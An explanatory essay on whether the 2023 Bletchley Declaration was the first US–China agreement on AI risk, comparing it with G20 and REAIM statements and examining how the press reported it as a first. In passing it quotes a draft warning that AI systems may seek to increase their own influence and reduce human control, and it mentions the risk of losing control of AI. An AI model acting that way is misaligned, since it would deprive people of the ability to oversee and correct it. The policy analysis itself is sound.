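# Was the 2023 Bletchley Declaration the first US–China agreement on AI risk?

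## The Bletchley summit and how it was reported as a first

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government, which hosted the summit, presented the declaration as a world first. Much of the press also called it a first, though the people who used the word that week did not all mean the same thing. Whether it was the first agreement between the United States and China on AI risks, as the coverage could suggest, depends on what counts as an agreement and which risks are meant.

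### The summit and its purpose

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the summit and gave his reasons in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said that AI crosses borders, so Britain could not handle the matter alone. Governments had no shared understanding of the dangers, he added, so he promised, six days before the declaration came out, to push for the "first ever international statement about the nature of these risks".

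The UK government planned a small summit, limited to around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its public introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists five objectives. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action. The others were future international work, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and showing what safe AI could do for people. Officials wanted the discussion to focus on misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, where an advanced system does not stay in line with human values and intentions. They preferred to leave bias, misinformation and mass automation to national governments and to international bodies that they acknowledged were already working on such risks, including the OECD and the Council of Europe.

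Several of the "first" claims depend on the term "frontier AI". British officials used it for "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In 2023 this chiefly meant the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023). The text that the countries endorsed, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has nearly the same definition but adds certain narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The models that meet the definition change as more advanced ones appear. Dario Gil, IBM's director of research, who was at the summit, objected to the phrase "frontier model" and asked for more rigorous language, according to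 The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023).

The Bletchley Declaration is a non-binding political statement. A treaty, by contrast, creates duties under international law, which states usually take on by signing the text and then ratifying it at home. In the declaration, governments "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage", but they take on no legal obligation, and the text has no ratification clause or penalties. It ends with a list of the countries represented. When New Zealand joined almost a year later, on 23 October 2024, the British government recorded this in one line under the list. Ministers and journalists often said that countries had "signed" the declaration, but "endorsed" is more accurate.

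### The invitation to China

Britain invited China when relations between the two were poor. The Independent attributed this to several security disputes, including one in which police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. On 26 October Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed that China had accepted, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

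Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that she wanted Britain to work with its allies. According to Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (2023), she also wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But not all Conservative critics of China opposed the invitation. Bob Seely, who had pressed for a tougher line on Beijing, called it "broadly good news" because he thought China should not be shut out of the conversation before it had begun.

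Sunak defended inviting China in a speech at the Royal Society. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" the world's leading AI powers, and that the invitation was the right decision even though it was not easy. He admitted that he could not be certain China would attend.

The Chinese delegation came, though the British kept it at some distance. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, quotes Dowden as saying that certain sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" them. Forrest and Devlin had reported before the summit that the Chinese would not be invited to the second day. Yet Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, wrote a week later that China's representative did attend the closed meetings of government leaders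 that day, and that nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. The later account may well be right, since Forrest and Devlin were describing a plan and Hall and Ray were writing after the event, but Hall and Ray do not explain how they knew.

Some Americans shared Truss's doubts. Michael Kratsios, who had been chief technology officer of the United States under President Trump and was by then an executive at Scale AI, told The Washington Post that he was "extremely disappointed" to see the Chinese government included. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 2 November, Sunak presented China's endorsement as the answer to such critics. He recalled that some had told him not to invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and said, "Both were wrong." He therefore had good political reasons to emphasize that the United States and China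 had both endorsed the declaration.

### Wu Zhaohui and Gina Raimondo on one stage

At the opening plenary on 1 November, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, sat next to Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, and both gave speeches on how their countries were responding to AI risks. The Washington Post called it a rare meeting of high-level officials at a time of economic tension. Raimondo said that nations must "search for global solutions to global problems" even as they "compete vigorously". She also announced an American AI safety institute, a week after Sunak had announced a British one.

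Wu said that China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides" and to contribute to an international mechanism involving the whole world. According to the Reuters report in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), he asked for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and for AI that "always remains under human control". An American or British official could have said much the same up to this point.

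Two other passages were more pointed. Wu said that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI". He also called for the world to share knowledge of AI and to "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms", words that Coulter, Sandle and James took from the official translation. Open release means publishing a model so that anyone can download it and build on it. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) reports that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, heard tension with the United States in both remarks. Drexel said that China benefits from open release, while some in the West were moving away from it for fear of misuse, and that the line about equal rights alluded to American limits on chip exports.

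The Chinese delegation also brought its own text, the Global AI Governance Initiative. China had launched it two weeks earlier, on 18 October, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas development programme. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) describes the initiative as a set of Chinese proposals on development, security and governance. Wu presented it to the plenary and asked for developing countries to have more say in how the world governs AI, according to Gale and Xing's *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (2023). Beijing used Bletchley at least partly to promote this initiative, and that shows in how Chinese state media covered the event.

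### What exactly was a first?

The UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), issued on the first day of the summit, said that leading AI nations had reached a "world-first agreement" establishing a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. A summary line above this said that "28 countries convened by the UK", with the US, the EU and China among the participants, had agreed for the first time on the "opportunities, risks and need for international action on frontier AI". Both claims are limited to frontier AI. The second is also limited to countries "convened by the UK", which makes it almost impossible to refute, since Britain had not convened such a group on AI before.

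Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, kept to the same limits. In a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE (2023), she said that "for the first time, we now have countries agreeing" to look collectively at the risk around frontier AI. Sunak went beyond those limits in his speech on the second day. He listed the risks the summit had considered, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to misuse and the complete loss of control of AI, and called the declaration "the first ever international statement about the nature of all those risks". He added that every nation at the summit had signed it, "including the US and China". His claim is much broader than the one in his government's press release, so an earlier international statement about biased algorithms would count against his claim but not against the press release.

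Journalists and trade bodies mostly made the bigger claim, or one bigger still. The Washington Post wrote of the "first clear international declaration on a potentially world-altering technology", which widens the subject from the risks of frontier AI to AI in general, though "clear" leaves some room for earlier, less clear declarations. The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade called the declaration "now the first global statement on AI safety", without attributing the claim to anyone. OODA Loop's news brief *US, China and 26 other nations agree to co-operate over AI development* (2023) called it the "first global commitment of its kind" and, a few lines later, the first global statement "on the need to regulate the development of AI". Meyer called it "the first of its kind" without specifying the kind. Others were more careful. RTÉ's *'World-first' Bletchley declaration on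 AI safety agreed* (2023) and, a month later, the law firm Sidley's *'World-First' Agreement on AI Reached* (2023) both put "world-first" in quotation marks and attributed it to the British.

Reuters reported a different "first". It described the attendance of Wu, a Chinese vice-minister, alongside American and European leaders and the heads of technology companies as "a first for Western efforts to manage the safe development of AI". That claim was about Wu's presence and would have been just as true if the summit had ended without a declaration. A few days later, in *Bletchley Declaration*, an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Naderi (2023) reworked Reuters' wording, calling Wu's mention of a shared oversight strategy "a first for Chinese attempts to oversee the safe development of AI".

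Xinhua, China's state news agency, did not describe anything at the summit as a first. Its *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, datelined 1 November, covers Wu's speech, the Global AI Governance Initiative and the delegation's plea for developing countries. It says the delegation would hold bilateral talks with unnamed "relevant countries", but does not mention the Bletchley Declaration. The omission may mean little, because other Chinese state papers did report the declaration. Gale and Xing gave it a paragraph in China Daily, where they put the number of countries at 27, and Global Times put it in the headline. Neither paper described it as the first agreement between China and the United States. The closest either came was a remark to Global Times by Li Zonghui, a Chinese legal scholar, that people who one day look for the origin of AI governance will think of the declaration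 first.

The strict claim, that this was the first agreement between the United States and China on AI or its risks, seems to be rarely made explicitly. None of the ministers and outlets above made it. The closest is a sentence by Sim in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, published in the South China Morning Post in the week of the summit. Sim calls the declaration the "first international agreement signed by both China and the United States" since a 2018 deal on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. But this claim is about agreements on any subject over five years, and it leaves open whether the two countries had agreed on anything about AI before. It is also doubtful, because the Arctic deal is a binding treaty, which the declaration is not, and because Washington and Beijing signed a trade agreement in January 2020. The claim can be true only if "international"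 means having more than two parties.

Readers could easily have inferred the strict claim from the news coverage. Headlines had no room for all 28 countries, but editors kept the United States and China because they made the story interesting. The South China Morning Post ran one Reuters story as *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) and another as *US, China and EU agree to work together on AI risks* (2023). The Washington Post came closest to suggesting the claim outright. It reported in its headline that "global adversaries and allies" had reached a "first agreement on containing AI risks", and its second paragraph identified the adversaries as the United States and China. Together, these details imply a first US–China agreement on AI risk, although the Post never wrote that. Hall and Ray wrote at the time that the headlines had mostly been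 about the "remarkable feat" of getting China, the EU and the United States to sign anything together.

### The versions to be tested

The strictest form of the claim is that the declaration was the first bilateral agreement on AI risk, meaning a text that the American and Chinese governments settled with each other. But the declaration had 27 other endorsers, and official talks on AI between the two governments alone came later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) places the first such dialogue in Geneva, six months after November 2023.

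The claim can also be read to include agreements that other countries joined. On this reading, the declaration was the first joint statement on any kind of AI risk that both the US and China had endorsed. This is roughly what Sunak told the summit and what the Post's headline suggested. The claim, read this way, would be false if both governments had endorsed even one earlier text on a harm from AI, whether that harm involved privacy, biased decisions or weapons.

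The British press release and Donelan claimed more narrowly that the declaration was the first joint statement on frontier AI. Earlier statements about AI in general do not refute that claim. To do so, an earlier text would need the backing of both the United States and China and would have to address the risks of the most capable general-purpose models.

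## What the declaration committed its endorsers to

The governments agreed to do fairly little, which matters because every version of the "first" claim treats the declaration as an agreement. The text published by the UK government has ten paragraphs. Most of its sentences record what governments think about AI, and they "resolve" to do something in only four sentences.

### The text, verb by verb

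The declaration uses "affirm" five times and "reaffirm" once, mostly to introduce opinions. Governments affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and that it is "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI. They also affirm that those who develop frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. This last statement is more specific, but the declaration assigns no one to hold companies to it.

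"Recognise" is weaker still. Governments recognise that this is "a unique moment to act" and that countries "should consider the importance of" regulation that is proportionate and favours innovation. A government could satisfy the second point just by considering such regulation. "Encourage" appears once, where the governments ask "all relevant actors" to be open and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. The request covers a company's plans and does not mention publishing test results.

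The promises begin about halfway through. Governments resolve to:

1. work together on "the broad range of risks posed by AI";
2. "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier AI, bring in more countries, and "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, including at future AI safety summits;
3. support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety";
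4. "sustain an inclusive global dialogue" and continue research on frontier AI safety.

The declaration also sets out a two-part agenda. The first part is to identify risks "of shared concern" and build a scientific understanding of them that keeps pace as AI improves. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country sets its own rules according to the level of risk. Here the governments mention more openness from companies, tools for safety testing, and more expertise in the public sector.

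The scientific part of the declaration led to a project within a day. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), the countries at Bletchley agreed on 2 November to support an international report on frontier AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. China is on the list of countries, and Sunak said that every country had committed to nominate experts. This was probably the most concrete commitment that the United States and China both made at the summit.

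### What the qualifiers leave open

The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" twice. In the agenda, for example, governments undertake to build "respective" policies to ensure safety, "collaborating as appropriate", while recognising that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

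"Respective" means that the United States, for example, writes its own policy and need not match anyone else's. Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that two days before the declaration, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the government when training potentially dangerous models. That order would count as a risk-based policy, but so would a much weaker one, because the declaration sets no minimum. "Collaborating as appropriate" lets American officials decide that sharing test results with Beijing is inappropriate. If Congress never passes a law on frontier AI, they can cite national circumstances. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which the sentence did not prohibit. China has the same latitude. Almost the only way a government could contradict the sentence is to announce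 that it will have no policy on these risks at all, and it would face no penalty for doing so.

The declaration puts no limit on how powerful a model may be or how anyone may develop one. It sets no deadline for any policy, and the only future date in it is the hope of "meeting again in 2024". It gives governments no way to check on each other and no penalties to impose. It does not mention military AI. The United States and China owe each other nothing specific under it, since the text names them only in the closing list. On 17 October, as Henshall noted, Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and it could endorse the declaration without loosening them.

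These gaps were deliberate. Perrigo writes that officials did not try to agree on enforceable guardrails at Bletchley. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants did discuss stronger measures. Several suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and one proposal was that developers should sometimes have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Participants left these ideas for later summits.

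### The risk paragraph

The fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, best supports the British claim of a first. In it, the governments name "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the two dangers that British officials had wanted the summit to focus on. They add that these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which are therefore hard to predict.

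The governments say they are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about existing risks that frontier AI "may amplify", giving disinformation as the only example. In the declaration's strongest sentence, they say there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the models' most significant capabilities. They do not estimate how likely this harm is or mention human extinction.

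An earlier draft was blunter. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quote a version dated 16 October which warned that "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text replaced this with "unintended issues of control". It also changed the models' "most dangerous capabilities" to their "most significant" ones, and "potentially dangerous" to "potentially harmful". The UK government's press release on 1 November still had "potentially dangerous", perhaps because someone wrote it from the old draft. It is unclear who asked for the changes, so there is no good reason to attribute them to China. Both the United States and China endorsed a final text that still contained the word "catastrophic".

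The declaration's preceding paragraph covers AI more widely. It lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and other matters as needing attention, in wording close to that of a G20 statement from two months earlier.

### "Signed" or "endorsed", and by how many

The published text has no signature block, so a country's place on the closing list of those "represented" at the summit serves as its signature. The British press release refers to "countries endorsing the Declaration", but it also quotes Donelan calling it an agreement "signed by attendees". A week later, Scully (2023) described it as "signed by 28 governments" in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a ministerial statement to Parliament. The word "signed" does little harm in everyday speech, but a reader told that the United States and China "signed" something may well imagine a treaty.

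Endorsing the declaration involved little procedure. New Zealand joined late, in October 2024, and seems to have needed little more than an announcement by Judith Collins, its science and technology minister, in the government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

The original list has 28 countries and the European Union, so Henshall's "29 countries" counts the EU as a country. The British press release contributed to the confusion, because the "28 countries" in its summary line seem to include the EU, while its main text has 28 countries "as well as the EU". Other sources, including *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* and O'Keeffe (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration*, give 27. They may have left out Britain as the host, though neither explains the figure. Mexico appears on the second day's list for the scientific report but not on the declaration's. New Zealand has since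 joined the declaration, so "29 countries" is now correct, with the EU counted separately.

### The second day's testing plan

On 2 November a smaller group went further. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair of the summit, names the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not list China or any Chinese company.

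The group planned for governments and companies to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. Each government recognised a growing role in ensuring that outside testers examine the frontier models developed in its own country. The governments would also plan to share results with other countries where a model would be used, and to develop common testing standards "in due course".

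This is more specific than anything in the declaration, and Matt Warman, a Conservative former digital minister, told PoliticsHome that it was "much deeper". But it also has plenty of qualifiers. Governments plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and to share results where they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They also expect to work with governments that have "aligned interests", a description that did not closely fit the United States and China in 2023.

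The plan was not binding either. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, welcomed it in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* but warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Perrigo found that it lacked detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain early or priority access to their models in June, and Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added. He also did not say whether governments would get the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or only be able to send the models questions.

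### Where was China on 2 November?

Wu Zhaohui was at Bletchley that day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that his ministry confirmed he had attended a ministerial meeting, although he was missing from the official handshakes and group photograph. This supports what Hall and Ray wrote a few days later.

He may still not have been in the room for the testing agreement. The UK government's October programme had two tracks for the second day. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, and "in parallel" Donelan would meet her international counterparts. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the governments expected at Sunak's first session, and China was not among them. The South China Morning Post later reported that Chinese officials came on both days but were not invited to one public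 meeting on AI's safety and security risks.

British officials never gave a clear reason. The closest they came was Dowden's remark the day before about sessions for "like-minded countries". When a journalist asked Sunak why Britain had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly, but said he had got the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. A government spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries, and the Chinese ministry told reporters to ask the British. Reuters mentions two other possible explanations for China's low profile: Britain wanted to present a united front, and Wu was junior to the others present.

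Most likely, then, Britain did not invite China to the testing session, and Wu sat in one of the meetings that ran alongside it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes one that Donelan chaired, on the scientific report and election disinformation. But this is an inference, since Hall and Ray place Wu in the closed meetings of "government leaders".

It is also unclear whether anyone offered China the testing text. The Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to it. If China was asked and refused, that would be evidence that it opposed the plan, whereas if it was never asked, that would mainly be evidence of whom Britain and its allies trusted. Wu had called for risk-based testing in his speech the day before, so China was at least not against testing in principle.

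### Was the declaration too vague?

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gave perhaps the harshest verdict in *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, calling the declaration a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" whose only commitment was to work together. That undercounts the declaration's four resolutions, but the criticism is mostly fair because all four refer governments back to "existing international fora". Hall and Ray suggested that "nebulous long-term risks" may have been easier for so many countries to agree on than immediate and divisive problems such as election disinformation.

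Defenders replied that countries had to agree on the problem first. Sunak told the summit that until that week the world "did not even have a shared understanding of the risks", so seeking one was the first step. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and has often warned of existential risk, told Perrigo that a summit like this was where "the groundwork gets laid" and that governments make policy elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, agreed that this came first but did not think it was enough. He said in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* that the test would be whether countries cooperated on "concrete governance steps" afterwards.

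The reply is partly right, because governments that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree on rules for it. The chair's summary records that participants still differed over which risks to prioritize. But ten of the same governments agreed on a testing plan the next day, so a lack of shared understanding cannot be the only reason for the vague wording. The declaration was probably vague in part because of who had to endorse it. The United States was ready to plan tests with its allies, and there is no public sign that anyone proposed it do the same with China.

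## AI statements both countries had already joined

Before the Bletchley summit, the United States and China had endorsed at least three international statements on AI risks. Two came from the G20, a forum of major economies that adopts joint statements by consensus, and one came from a summit in The Hague on military AI. Like the Bletchley Declaration, none of the three is legally binding.

### The G20 AI Principles of June 2019

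The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. AI was on a G20 agenda for the first time, according to The Japan Times. It was unclear whether the ministers could agree on principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted a month earlier. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries had backed those principles, but China and Russia had not.

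The G20 ministers committed to an approach guided by the "G20 AI Principles", which they drew from the OECD text and described as non-binding (G20, 2019). China had not joined the OECD text, but it accepted these principles through the G20.

Nobody signed the statement, so the evidence that both countries joined comes from its wording. The ministers recorded that the meeting "gathered all G20 members", and they marked where they disagreed. For example, they wrote that only "many members" affirmed the need for stronger rules on industrial subsidies, which the United States, Japan and Europe were pressing for with China in mind. On AI, they wrote without any such reservation that "the G20 supports" the principles. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* also reports an agreement on AI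 principles, the G20's first. The G20's leaders took up the same principles at their Osaka summit later that month.

One of the principles is plainly about risk. Under it, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", and should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. Those who develop or operate AI should keep records that let others trace how a system reached its results, and should manage risk at every phase of the system's life, including risks to privacy, digital security and safety, and the risk of bias. Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers mention disruption to jobs and new digital divides.

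The ministers were more cautious about their own duties. The G20 "supports" the principles, which are mainly for AI actors, but only "takes note of" a second set of recommendations, which are for governments. An endorsement of this kind is also limited evidence. China endorsed the principle that AI actors should respect "human rights and democratic values", for example. A reader can fairly doubt that the phrase changed anything in China, but the same doubt applies to what China endorsed at Bletchley.

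### The REAIM Call to Action of February 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea organised a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, which ended with a 25-point call to action. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) notes worldwide concern about unreliable systems, unclear liability and "the risk of unintended escalation". Its endorsers acknowledge that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the consequences of using AI in armed forces. They undertake to work to keep humans responsible for decisions, and stress human oversight while recognising that people have limited time and capacity to provide it.

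They also warn that adopting AI too early, "without sufficient research, testing and assurance", could cause inadvertent harm, and that adopting it too late could put a country at a military disadvantage. Wichuta Teeratanabodee, an analyst in Singapore, found the text broad and short of concrete plans, and suggested in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2023) that governments should at least have promised national roadmaps that could be checked at the next summit.

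Accounts differ on the number of endorsers. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, gave "more than 60 countries", and Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* gave 60. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put the number at 57 states. Boulanin's chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, also gives 57 and adds that 80 states took part. The Dutch government published an official list, headed *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*, with its announcement, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023).

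The later count of 57 endorsers is probably more accurate. Boulanin, who attended the summit, writes that the organisers listed states as endorsers unless they opted out, and that governments received the final text very late. Some countries in the first count may have opted out afterwards, though no account confirms this.

The dispute does not affect the United States or China. Reuters, Courthouse News and Teeratanabodee all name both as endorsers, and Just Security counts every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Chinese diplomats are very unlikely to have overlooked the opt-out rule in 2023, even if China endorsed the call only by staying silent. India, Brazil and South Africa opted out, so a large country could easily do so. China also declined to endorse the next summit's text in 2024, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse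 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

### New Delhi, and the wording that Bletchley reused

G20 leaders adopted a declaration in New Delhi on 9 September 2023, less than eight weeks before Bletchley. In its section on AI, they reaffirmed the 2019 principles and promised to work together to "mitigate risks" and hold further discussions on governing AI internationally (G20, 2023). They recorded "different views and assessments of the situation" on the war in Ukraine, but the section on AI contains no reservation from the United States, China or any other member.

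Much of the Bletchley Declaration's general language on AI comes from this section or from the 2019 statement. Both the New Delhi and the Bletchley texts have a list of matters that governments need to address. It starts with human rights, goes on to transparency and explainability, and ends with data protection. The lists have the same eleven items in the same order, and the only item that differs is "biases", which became "bias mitigation". Other phrases match nearly as well:

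| Earlier G20 wording | Bletchley wording |
|---|---|
| "ethics, biases, privacy, and data protection must be addressed" (2023) | "ethics, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection needs to be addressed" |
| "Will pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" (2023) | "should consider the importance of a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach" |
| "takes into account the risks associated with the use of AI" (2023) | "takes into account the risks associated with AI" |
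| "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All" (2023, a heading) | "harnessed responsibly for good and for all" |
| "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" (2019) | "foster public trust and confidence in AI systems" |

The shared wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The governments at Bletchley welcomed "the recognition that" these matters need attention, which suggests that the recognition came earlier. The British also had a good reason to borrow the G20 wording. Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley belong to the G20, as does the EU, so more than half of the governments present had accepted the wording in September and would have found it hard to object in November.

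The Bletchley text is weaker on regulation than the September text it was modelled on, because it changed "will pursue" to "should consider the importance of". The United States and China therefore promised slightly less about AI in general in November than they had two months earlier.

### What had no counterpart

Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, neither the two G20 texts nor the REAIM call singles out frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The omission is most telling in the New Delhi declaration, which was written about ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It mentions the "rapid progress of AI" but links that progress only to prosperity and a larger digital economy.

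The earlier texts also did not describe a danger that a system might escape its developers' control, though they contain related ideas. The 2019 principles call for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", New Delhi's list includes human oversight, and the REAIM endorsers wanted humans to stay accountable for military decisions. These are all instructions for people to supervise a tool. At Bletchley, the governments acknowledged that the tool itself might not do what people intend, even when nobody misuses it.

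The Bletchley Declaration's reference to "catastrophic" harm is also new. The closest earlier idea is unintended escalation in the REAIM call. Such escalation could certainly be catastrophic between two nuclear powers, but the call does not say so.

It is less clear whether Bletchley's position on safety testing was new. The REAIM endorsers had already warned against adopting military AI without enough testing, but they had not given developers of powerful civilian models a special responsibility to test them, as governments did at Bletchley. The 2019 principles had already covered "misuse", but only as one of the conditions in which a system should work safely, and they did not mention cyberattacks or biotechnology.

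### How little a G20 pledge demands

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep their summit promises. For the year after the New Delhi summit, it examined the promise to cooperate on AI and to "further discussions on international governance". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gives all 20 members, including the United States, China and Russia, the top score of +1, meaning full compliance.

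A member needed to act both to promote cooperation and to further the discussions, but even a verbal affirmation could count as an action. The analysts measured members against what their leaders had promised, which was mostly to keep talking. A perfect score is therefore very little evidence that AI became safer in any of the 20 members.

Raina and Batra count attending Bletchley, along with the declaration, among the actions of China, Australia, Brazil and France, but a country could score +1 without attending. Argentina was not there and also scored +1, partly for two UN resolutions that the General Assembly adopted by consensus. Their closing explanation for China cites those resolutions, bilateral talks and the forums China had organised, but not Bletchley.

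According to the Toronto group, China went to Bletchley partly to fulfil a promise that it and the United States had both made in September. This counts against the idea that the two countries began to agree about AI at Bletchley.

### Weapons, UNESCO and bilateral statements

Another possible earlier agreement dates from 2019, when states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts particular types of weapon, adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The states decide by consensus, and the United States and China both take part, so neither can have blocked them. According to Boulanin, several observers thought the REAIM call went no further than these principles. They are a weaker candidate than the G20 texts because they officially cover "emerging technologies" in such weapons, not AI in general.

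UNESCO's November 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is much broader, but it does not count as a joint statement. China was a member of UNESCO at the time, but the United States had left at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023. Rejoining did not mean endorsing everything UNESCO had adopted in the meantime.

The American and Chinese governments seem to have made no bilateral statement on AI before the Bletchley Declaration. On 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to set up official talks on the subject.

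### The first international agreement since 2018?

The United States and China both signed the UN treaty on biodiversity in the high seas on 20 September 2023, the day it opened for signature and six weeks before Bletchley. Sim's claim that the declaration was their first international agreement since 2018 is therefore wrong, even if "international" covers only agreements with more than two parties.

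The Bletchley Declaration was not the first US–China agreement, whether the word "agreement" includes non-binding statements or only treaties. The two countries had made several non-binding statements together through the G20 since 2018, on AI and many other subjects. The high seas treaty also came before the declaration, which is not a treaty.

### A verdict on each version

The strictest version, that this was the first bilateral agreement on AI risk, is false, because the declaration was not bilateral.

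The headlines' version is also false. The United States and China had jointly endorsed a statement on AI risks in June 2019, more than four years before Bletchley, and did so again in The Hague and New Delhi. The broadest press claims are false for the same reason. For example, Silicon UK's *UK, US, China, EU Sign Declaration Of AI's Danger* (2023) called the declaration "the first international declaration on AI". Sunak's claim about "all those risks" is harder to settle. The 2019 principles cover bias, which was on his list, so Bletchley was not the first international statement on at least one of the risks he named. He may have meant that no earlier statement covered the whole range, from bias to loss of control, and none of the texts above does.

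The declaration was the first US–China agreement on AI risk in a narrow sense, because no earlier statement that both countries endorsed deals specifically with the risks of frontier AI. That claim is safer than the British government's description of the declaration as a "world-first agreement", which ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023) repeated almost word for word. On 30 October, two days before the declaration, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes Britain and the United States, had welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The British government could reply that a code for companies is not a shared understanding of risk among 28 countries, but the clearest difference between the two texts is that China endorsed only the Bletchley Declaration.

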